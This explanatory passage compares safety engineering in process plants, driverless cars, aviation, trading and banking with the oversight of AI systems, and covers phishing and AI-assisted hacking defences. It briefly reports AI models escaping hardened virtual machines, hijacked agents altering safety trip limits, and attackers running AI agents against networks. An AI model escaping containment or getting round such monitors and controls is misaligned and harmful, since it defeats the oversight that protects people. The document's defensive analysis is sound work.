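The alarm must have one obvious response, which the plant has written down and the operator has practised. It should stand out from other alarms and stay visible while the problem lasts. The plant also has to prevent alarm floods, in which one disturbance sets off more alarms than anyone can handle. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the safety function includes everything from the sensor to the valve that the operator closes. If a plant claims that an alarm cuts the risk by more than a factor of 10, that whole chain has to meet the standard for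 a safety system.

People who review AI outputs seldom have such clear instructions. Anthropic's paid testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. With a failure rate of 86% instead of 10%, the vessel would have an accident about once in 2,300 years. An important difference is that an alarm tells the operator something is wrong, while a reviewer has to discover it. A deployer could make review more like an operator's job by having software flag a specific problem and agreeing in advance what the reviewer should do about it.

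### Where the failure rates come from

The international standard for safety systems in process plants, IEC 61511, requires reliability data to come from similar devices in similar conditions. One of the largest collections of reliability data is the Norwegian *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), which draws on 54 oil and gas facilities and more than 3 billion operating hours for equipment above water. Equipment experts and operating staff reviewed about 30,000 maintenance records by hand to classify the failures.

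This collection is weaker on control logic, the part that determines how the system responds. The researchers had little field experience to draw on there, so they relied more on manufacturers' data and expert judgement than they did for valves and sensors.

Many safety devices sit idle until an emergency, so a fault can stay hidden until somebody tests them. If hidden faults occur at a steady rate and each test finds and repairs them, the probability that the device will fail when needed is roughly:

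probability of failure = faults per year × years between tests / 2

If a safety system develops a hidden fault once in 100 years and the plant tests it every year, it will fail 1 in 200 of the times it is needed. Testing it every two years instead raises that to 1 in 100.

Norway's offshore safety regulator publishes the results of such tests. Havtil reported these average failure rates for 2025:

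| Equipment | Tests failed | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 1% |
| Emergency shutdown valves on risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed | 1.6% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves, which release gas to lower the pressure | 1.4% | 1% |
| Relief valves | 2.5% | 4% |

These figures show that the industry is missing some of its own targets. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms also nearly doubled in a year, although the backlog of work most critical to safety fell somewhat. When a plant's tests are late, its operators cannot be sure that the shutdown system still fails only 1 time in 200.

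### Why language models have no comparable rates

Language models have handled far more requests than any valve has had tests, but nobody has sorted the failures among those requests into dangerous and harmless ones for a particular job, as the Norwegian teams did with their maintenance records. The US veterans' hospitals, for example, could not have identified which records were made with AI.

AI models also change more often than valves do. Developers replace them every few months, and deployers change their instructions and connected tools, so it is unclear how much of the earlier record still applies.

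The formula for hidden faults doesn't help either, because it assumes that a device works until it breaks, then stays broken until a test finds the fault. A language model can answer one question correctly and the next one wrongly without anything breaking. Passing a test therefore shows little about how the model will handle an unusual input later, especially one chosen by an attacker.

Running a model without incident takes a long time to prove much. If failures occur at a steady rate, a system needs about this many hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below a given target:

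hours needed = 3 / target rate per hour

HSE lets a plant claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for an ordinary control system. Showing that a model fails no more often than that would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which is about 34 years at one plant or one year at 34 plants. Showing that it meets the strictest target, one failure in a billion hours, would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

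Good protection can only partly make up for a poor controller. Suppose a language model ran the heater and overheated the vessel once a week. The operator would miss about five of those events a year, leaving the safety system to stop them. The same multiplication gives an accident every 38 years, but that estimate is unreliable. The 1-in-200 figure is meant for a safety system that has to act no more than about once a year, and an operator who hears the same alarm every week may start to ignore it.

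### Where AI fits in a plant's network

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance on AI in OT. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined them. They use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's network into levels, to describe where different kinds of AI typically belong:

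| Level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplies data for training models and spotting unusual readings |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pretrained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predictive models that forecast maintenance and advise operators |
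| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, possibly using data exported from the plant |

Language models are furthest from the machinery. The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body for control engineers, distinguishes generative AI from older kinds of machine learning and proposes "bright-line criteria" for regulators.

The agencies recommend that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving the system a lasting connection into the plant. For example, a pump could send its vibration readings to a business network, where a model predicts when the bearings will wear out. An engineer reads the prediction and decides whether to schedule a repair. Someone who took over the model could send the engineer bad advice but could not use the model's connection to reach the pump. The exported data still needs protection, because an attacker could study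 it to plan a more precise attack.

Plants should also set thresholds for returning to control without AI. For example, if a model chooses the pump's speed, the plant could switch back to the conventional controller whenever the chosen speed is outside a fixed range, or when the model's predicted pressure differs from the measured pressure by more than 5% for ten minutes. This works only if the conventional controller is ready to take over and the operators remember how to run the plant without the model. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose that skill.

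The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. They add that trouble can escalate before an operator notices, so human approval suits slow decisions, like changing a production target, much better than adjustments made many times a second. For fast decisions, the plant must rely on fixed limits and an independent trip. Operators may also tire of approving requests, as Claude Code's users can, so a plant that counts approval as a protective layer should measure how often operators reject bad recommendations.

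The agencies' strongest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, mainly because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies add that AI decisions can be hard to explain or audit, and that AI may respond too slowly for some processes. Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but safety calculations need a failure rate, which a higher average score does not provide.

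Separating networks cannot fully enforce this warning, because an engineer can still ask a chatbot on an office computer whether it is safe to bypass an alarm, and then follow the answer. The engineer has then based a safety decision on a language model's output, even though the model has no connection to the plant's control systems. Plants need a rule about such questions as well as separate networks.

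A plant may also acquire AI as part of equipment it buys for other reasons. The agencies suggest that buyers ask suppliers where a product uses AI, whether it can run without a constant internet connection, and how to turn off the AI features.

### Keeping parts of the plant apart

Network segmentation divides a plant's computers into zones and restricts what can pass between them. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which CISA published with other US departments in April 2026, explains how to do this in OT. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder is already in the network and checking each attempt to gain access, even from inside. The guide is mainly about human attackers, but the same barriers would restrict a malfunctioning AI agent.

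A firewall limits which messages can pass between zones. A jump host is a closely guarded computer that people must go through to reach the plant remotely. A data diode is hardware that lets information travel in only one direction, so a plant can send readings to a model without letting anything back in. CISA also recommends separating control systems from safety systems and designing each zone to keep working if it loses contact with the others.

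Segmentation can fail when someone carries a virus across an air gap on a memory stick, misconfigures a virtual network or writes a firewall rule that permits too much. CISA therefore tells plants not to assume that a system is secure just because it appears isolated.

Security measures designed for offices can cause accidents in a plant. A routine network scan may knock an old controller offline, and an expired encryption certificate could stop machines from communicating. Locking out an operator during an emergency could be worse than letting in an intruder. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that work for a limited time and leave a detailed record.

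The right response to an intrusion depends on where the intruder is. If someone has compromised the safety network, CISA suggests that it may be best to shut down the plant, accepting a financial loss to avoid a physical accident. If the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering computer, the plant may be able to keep running. Cutting network connections can disrupt a process, so security staff need to agree with operators beforehand on what they can safely disconnect and for how long.

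### Power grids and nuclear plants

The agencies' guidance on AI is voluntary, but parts of the power industry have binding cybersecurity rules. In March 2026, FERC (2026), the US federal energy regulator, published its approval of 11 revised standards for the high-voltage grid that let companies run several virtual machines on one physical computer. FERC expects this to improve security and make it easier to respond to threats. However, systems that once ran on different machines may then share one, with software separating them. OpenAI's models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, so a utility should be cautious about running an AI agent on the same hardware as critical controls.

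These standards cover cybersecurity, so a utility could follow them all and still use a model that forecasts demand badly. Grid operators limit that risk by keeping people in charge of decisions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that give operators of the Texas grid information and recommendations at critical moments. The paper surveys current and possible uses but does not test whether operators make better decisions with the tools.

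Nuclear rules are stricter about separating control systems from protection systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria require a reactor's protection system to remain reliable if any single part of the control system fails. The protection system must also fail into a safe state if it loses power. These requirements apply whatever software the control system uses, so a plant with a more intelligent controller would still have to meet them.

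### When attackers target the safety system

Layers-of-protection analysis treats failures as accidents, but an attacker can cause the dangerous condition and disable the protection at the same time. In *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a Russian government employee and others tried to do this in 2017 by breaking into a foreign refinery and installing malware known as Triton on its safety system. They allegedly designed the malware to let the plant run in an unsafe state while everything appeared normal.

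If Triton had worked, it could have removed two layers of protection at once, since an operator who sees normal readings has no reason to act. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut down the refinery twice because it was designed to stop the process when a fault occurred. This failsafe design helped, but the plant was also lucky that the attackers made a mistake. In March 2022, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the institute behind the attack was still targeting energy companies.

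The Triton malware is a reason to keep AI systems away from the safety system as well as the controller. A maintenance agent that could change the trip limits would let anyone who hijacked it bypass the plant's main automatic protection. A mechanical relief valve would still work, because it has no software to attack.

A separate campaign in the same announcement shows both the value and the limits of segmentation. Hackers breached the business network of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, where the computers had no direct connection to control equipment. That separation may have protected the plant, though the announcement does not say whether the hackers tried to go further. In an earlier phase, the group had hidden malware in legitimate software updates, which customers then installed. The malware reached more than 17,000 devices, including controllers at energy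 companies. A plant that accepts updated AI models from a supplier takes a similar risk, so it should test each update on separate equipment first.

### Evidence that the advice works

The best outcome data come from plants with conventional controls. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, counted 120 near-misses with the potential to cause a major accident on the Norwegian shelf in 2002, and between 30 and 40 a year recently. It thinks companies have become better at managing the risk. That is plausible, but the industry changed in many ways over those two decades, so the figures cannot show how much of the fall came from independent shutdown systems or any other single measure.

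No comparable record exists for AI in OT. The December 2025 guidance includes a worked example in which a fictional company aims to cut downtime by 25% using a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Neither that guidance nor the zero-trust guide reports how many plants follow the advice, or compares accidents and intrusions at plants that do and don't. The agencies also say current AI standards are mostly written for office systems, which leaves plants without an agreed test.

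Plants could start to fill the gap by recording every time they hand control back from an AI system, along with the reason, the version of the model and the hours it had run. Suppose that 50 plants used the same version for a year and had to take back control 20 times because the model had made a dangerous error. A regulator that pooled their records would get:

20 / (50 × 8,760 hours) = about 0.00005 dangerous errors an hour

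That is one error per plant every two and a half years, about four times the rate of overheating in the vessel example. An engineer could use that rate in the calculation, but only for that version of the model and for plants that use it in the same way.

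## How transport and finance limit automated decisions

A shutdown system in a chemical plant can act on a single reading, such as the pressure in a vessel. Cars, aircraft and trading systems face conditions that change from minute to minute, and switching them off does not always make them safe. A car that stops in a freeway lane is a hazard, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a firm that stops trading still owns whatever it has bought. Engineers and regulators therefore have to decide when an automated system may act and what should happen when it may not.

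### The operating envelope of a driverless car

An operating envelope is the set of conditions and limits within which an automated system may act. Car regulators call it the operational design domain. In California, a company describes the envelope in its permit application and needs the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve it.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a large driverless taxi service in the United States. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the envelope that the DMV approved in November 2025:

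| Condition | Where or when the cars may drive themselves |
|---|---|
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |
| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads and parking lots |
| Speed | Roads with any speed limit |
| Weather | Rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |

These limits are wide, but Waymo can set tighter ones for some or all of its cars, for example near certain road features or in bad weather. Waymo also had to submit an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area to a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). According to CPUC's *Staff Review and Disposition* (2026), Waymo filed the plan in January and the commission approved it in August.

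Some limits of the operating envelope are easy to detect. A car can compare its position with a map and refuse a trip that would leave the permitted area. Weather limits are harder to detect, because the car has to judge from its sensors how much snow is on the road. Waymo's cars also slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, well before they reach a limit.

If a car meets conditions outside its limits, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. California's definition requires only a low-risk condition, since no stopping place is perfectly safe. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) explains that its software chooses where to stop by considering parking law, road type, free kerb space, nearby road users and the congestion a stopped car would cause. The car can also send remote staff a query about a confusing scene, and they can suggest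 what to do, such as a route around an obstruction.

European Union approval rules require a car to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions, and the approval itself includes limits on weather, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. These rules will matter to Waymo in Munich, where winters can be snowy and the company plans to start a service in late 2027.

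### Waymo's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways there. The department's reason, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, was that the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

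Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. After similar incidents in May, the DMV imposed an earlier restriction and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. TechCrunch reported in June that the company was recalling nearly 4,000 cars to stop them driving into highway construction zones. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the DMV found that the cars were still entering closures.

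After the November order, Waymo again paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City service continued, with more than half a million rides a week. Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problem.

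Route 101 was a permitted road, so the approved list of roads could not have kept the cars out of the closure. The cars had to detect that part of a permitted road was temporarily forbidden, which is difficult. Banning freeways altogether made the task easy, because a car needs only a map to determine whether it is about to join one. However, passengers lose every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have gone well.

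A regulator needs the power to impose such a narrow restriction. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let the department limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending its whole service. The rules also let local emergency officials send companies an electronic boundary around an incident. Cars inside it must start leaving within two minutes, and others may not enter. Road agencies could do the same for construction work, so that cars wouldn't rely entirely on recognising cones and signs, but someone would have to update the boundaries as crews moved along the road.

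### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that the cars had about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of comparable human drivers. The rate was 0.67 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less common.

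The company's own crashes came from reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator. It built the human benchmark in several steps:

1. It took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the areas where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which exclude freeways.
2. It raised the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of such crashes that nobody reports to the police.
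3. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes.

It then compared vehicles involved in crashes per mile, regardless of fault. The adjustment for unreported crashes is uncertain because it is a national estimate, and reporting rates may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

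Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures compare Waymo with the people now on the road, not with a sober, attentive driver. The reduction was much larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%), mostly because the human crash rate was far higher in San Francisco. It was also larger for injury crashes at intersections (96%) than for rear-end injury crashes (48%).

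Independent researchers have reached a similar result with older data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The analysis depended on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily, and other companies do not publish theirs. The institute's president said the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

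These studies measure the whole service, including sensors, software, maps, remote staff and company rules as well as the envelope. To isolate the envelope's effect, researchers would need to compare the same cars inside and outside it, perhaps with a safety driver on board. The weather limit probably explains little of the 82%, since none of the cities studied gets much snow. The geographic limit may explain more, if Waymo chose places that suit its software, although the benchmark partly corrects for this by using human crashes from the same places.

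The 82% figure also doesn't show whether the freeway ban was right. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them, and it counts only crashes, so it misses cars that enter a construction zone without hitting anybody. The average also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant changes to the cars make it hard to draw firm conclusions from their past record. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the service has grown so fast.

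### A simple monitor for a complex pilot

Aircraft engineers have a method for using a controller that they cannot fully verify. They call it run-time assurance, and ASTM International, a standards body, has published a standard for it, F3269. Suppose that a drone uses a neural network to inspect power lines and must never descend below 100 metres. The method would work like this:

1. The neural network proposes each movement.
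2. A separate monitor reads the drone's height and speed. Its program is short enough for engineers to check thoroughly.
3. Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the backup controller could still keep the drone above 100 metres if it took over now.
4. If the margin is about to run out, the monitor disconnects the neural network, and the backup controller pulls the drone up.
5. The monitor returns control only once the drone is well clear of the limit, so that the two controllers do not keep swapping.

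The handover has to happen before the drone reaches the limit, because the backup needs time and space to work. The height at which it must take over is:

handover height = minimum height + speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

If the drone is descending at 20 metres a second, the handover takes half a second and the backup can slow the descent by 5 metres a second every second, the result is:

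100 + 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 150 metres

At half the speed, the drone could safely go down to 115 metres before the handover. A fixed alarm at 150 metres would interrupt slow, harmless descents, and one at 115 metres would sound too late for fast ones.

The engineers have to prove that the monitor calculates correctly, that the backup works from every state in which it might take over, and that the neural network cannot interfere with either. They do not need to prove anything about the neural network itself. *Runtime Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2023 introduction by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, explains several ways to design such monitors.

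US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. The complex controller is usually a human pilot, who may become disoriented or pass out during a hard turn. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then gives control back. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

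The monitor's designers gave "do no harm" and "do not impede" the pilot priority over avoiding collisions. A system that interrupted normal flying too often would be dangerous in itself, and pilots would turn it off. The monitor protects only against the hazard it measures. It would not prevent a collision with another aircraft, and it could miss a new tower that was not on its map.

### Limits on automated trading

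A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake, so brokers check each order before it reaches the exchange. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2010 requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders whose size or price suggests an error. For example, if a client means to buy 1,000 shares at $50 but enters 1 million, a $5 million limit on single orders would stop the $50 million purchase.

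A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A person can activate it, or it can activate automatically after a certain loss. It does not undo completed trades, so the firm may still lose money on what it has bought.

Exchanges can also stop everyone from trading. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall normally triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price bands, which for most large companies run from 5% below to 5% above the average price of the past five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

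### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. According to an SEC order against the firm in October 2013, a technician had forgotten to install new software on one of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once turned this function on, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server started running the old code.

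The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and never retested the function, so it kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

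The firm checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. If the limit had been connected to the router, it could have stopped the trading when the position was about one three-thousandth of its final size.

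Knight's staff did not make up for the missing block. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff saw the positions growing but had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, and losses averaged about $10 million a minute while it ran. They tried to fix the router without stopping it, and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

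Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the 2010 rule. A firm can therefore have a legally required limit on paper that does not work in practice.

### Whether trading halts reduce harm

Limits on a single firm's orders are easy to justify because they can stop the firm from sending millions of orders by mistake. Halting a whole market also stops people who have good reasons to trade. It is hard to tell whether halts help, because they happen on days when prices would have been volatile anyway.

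Lee, Ready and Seguin dealt with this problem in a 1994 study of halts in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange. They compared each halt with a period when the price moved by a similar amount but trading continued. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than in the comparison periods, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The halts did not seem to calm trading, although the comparison could not fully account for differences in the news behind each price movement.

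Later evidence on automatic pauses is more mixed. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath studied the single-share pauses that US exchanges introduced after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The pauses interrupted short-term price trends and helped prices adjust to new information. But afterwards volatility rose and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

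Trading halts can bring forward the selling they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to later, which pushes the price closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on its first day. On the fourth day, prices fell 5% within about a quarter of an hour of opening, and the fall reached 7% within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

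Investors in China had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency, so the episode does not prove that the rule caused the falls. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how the rule could have contributed. In the paper's mathematical model, volatility rises sharply as the price approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Its analysis of market data supports this prediction. The paper also finds that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much trading is irrational speculation and how much helps people share risk.

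The effect varies between markets. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that under Taiwan's daily price limits, prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but the evidence of acceleration towards the lower one was weak. After US markets halted four times in March 2020, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody can observe what those days would have been like without halts. The gap between the first and second thresholds is also wider in the US than it was in China, which leaves more room for trading to settle after it resumes.

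The magnet effect occurs because people can anticipate a limit and change their behaviour, whereas the ground in the drone example does not react to the monitor. The operator of an AI system should expect a similar effect if users know that a daily quota is about to run out, or if an attacker knows how much activity will trigger a shutdown.

### Banks' rules for their models

Banks also use statistical models for slower decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the main American guidance on these models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version should be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

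The guidance covers how banks develop, test, monitor and govern models, including those they buy. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will fail to repay. Validation would include checking whether the model's assumptions make sense, then comparing the prediction with the share of borrowers who actually fail to repay. If that share is 4%, the bank could stop using the model for that group, or require a loan officer to approve each case until the model is corrected.

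The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, explains that regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. The regulators planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. Other laws still apply, such as those against discrimination in lending. But if a bank uses a language model to write credit reports, the guidance sets no standard for that model, though it may set one for the older statistical model that supplies the numbers.

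The guidance is also not enforceable, and the OCC says regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. This makes it much weaker than the SEC's rule on pre-trade checks. The guidance would probably not have applied to software like Knight's router, because it excludes programs that follow fixed rules without statistical or financial theory behind them. A bank needs separate controls for the software that carries out a model's decisions, because that software can turn a sound prediction into a disastrous order.

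### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The drone's monitor works because height is measurable, 100 metres is a clear limit, and pulling up is a safe response. Trading limits also use a measurable quantity, but stopping is less safe for a firm that already holds risky shares. Some uses of language models have all three features. McDermid and colleagues mention that a language model could plan routes for autonomous ships. Ordinary software could check the water depth along each proposed route and reject any that was too shallow for the ship. The ship would then keep to its last approved route, or hold its position if it could do so safely.

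Many language tasks lack at least one of them:

| Task | What software can measure | What could happen at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a ship's route | Depth of water and distance from the coast | Keep to the last approved route |
| Pay refunds | Money paid so far today | Send the case to a member of staff |
| Write a credit report | Whether the figures match the accounts, but not whether the judgement is sound | Have an analyst write the report |
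| Advise someone with chest pain | Very little that shows whether the advice is right | Give the emergency number, since silence could be dangerous |

A deployer can set a threshold for a safety classifier's score on a text, but that score is an estimate from another fallible model, whereas an instrument can measure a drone's height to a known accuracy. Engineers can also calculate how far the drone will fall before the backup takes effect, but they have no similar way to calculate how many more sentences a conversation can continue before the advice becomes harmful.

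The problem gets harder as the number of possible uses grows. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel or to an axle. Engineers assessing the motor on its own have to consider every arrangement, which the researchers found harder than assessing an actual car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a developer cannot write one envelope that suits them all.

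A deployer can write measurable limits for a particular product, and it helps if they restrict actions instead of words, as the online shop's refund cap does. When the words themselves can cause harm, as with medical advice, measurable limits will cover only a small part of the risk. The deployer then has to rely more on narrowing the subjects the system may discuss, and on people who have the time and knowledge to check its answers.

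## Defences at the places where harm would land

A trading halt stops a faulty program without anyone having to understand the fault. Downstream defences offer similar protection against fraud, hacking and biological weapons. They guard the bank account, server or DNA supplier that an attacker needs access to, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

### Fraud and phishing

Suppose an accountant gets an email that seems to come from a regular supplier, asking them to log in to a website and approve an invoice with new bank details. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a model asked to write this email may have no way to tell that it is fraudulent. For the fraud to succeed, though, the email still has to get past a filter, the fake website has to capture a usable login, and a bank has to send the money.

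The filter checks whether the message comes from the supplier's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. It looks up which computers may send mail for that domain and verifies a digital signature. It also looks for dangerous links and attachments. A language model can make the text more convincing, but that doesn't give the message a valid signature. An email sent from the supplier's hacked account would pass the domain check.

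Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, up to about 15 million a day would still get through, and Google can count only the ones it later learns about. In 2024 Google began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their messages, and unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users fell by 65%.

If the email gets through, the login method can still protect the account. Many companies ask for a code from a text message as well as a password, but someone who believes a fake website is real may type in both. A passkey or physical security key prevents this. When the accountant registers, the device creates a secret key tied to the real site's address. At each login, the device uses that key to sign a random number sent by the site. However convincing a fake site looks, its address is different, so the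 device will not sign in there.

In 2019 Google and researchers from two American universities measured what share of attempts to take over accounts each method blocked:

| Extra check at login | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

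The study is older than today's language models, and text-message codes may work less well now that criminals have better tools for using stolen ones. Security keys should hold up better because they don't rely on the user noticing anything. But they protect only the login. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, started with a stolen login token, which can give its holder access without a new login.

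Teaching people to recognise phishing seems to help much less. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months and found that training lowered the failure rate by only 1.7%.

If the accountant approves the invoice anyway, the bank can compare the supplier's name with the name on the receiving account and warn of a mismatch. Large British banks introduced this check in 2020. It can also catch a malfunction, such as an AI agent copying an account number wrongly. But people can ignore the warning, and the check doesn't help someone whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay a stranger.

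According to the trade association UK Finance, British losses from scams in which victims make the payment themselves fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, then rose again in the first half of 2025. Banks changed many other things in those years, so the figures do not show how much the name check contributed to the fall.

### Old weaknesses in software

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were running agent software originally meant for testing defences on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models. One such tool was reportedly used to break into the European Commission.

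These agents work faster than human attackers and search more thoroughly. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Bengio and colleagues list several such practices. Multi-factor authentication and regular searches for weaknesses help keep attackers out, separate network zones limit how far they can spread, and offline backups let an organisation rebuild its systems without paying a ransom.

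The NCSC's conclusion is an expert judgement about the attacks it knows of, not a measured success rate. The agents in those attacks were noisy and easy to detect, so the agency may have missed quieter ones, and it warns that future tools may be stealthier. The organisations that were attacked already had access to the same advice, but keeping every computer in a hospital up to date is much harder than knowing what would have stopped an attack.

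### The race to patch PHP

Good practice offers less protection against a flaw that has no patch yet. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released patches for two critical flaws. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the plan was to announce the flaws and patches together, but that details leaked first.

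InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. Many operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity by attackers began shortly after the release.

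The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. This protected the servers but locked out some visitors. By 26 October, SC Media UK was reporting successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass exploitation of real ones. That suggests the emergency response worked reasonably well, though no one could tell from early reports how many organisations the attackers had broken into.

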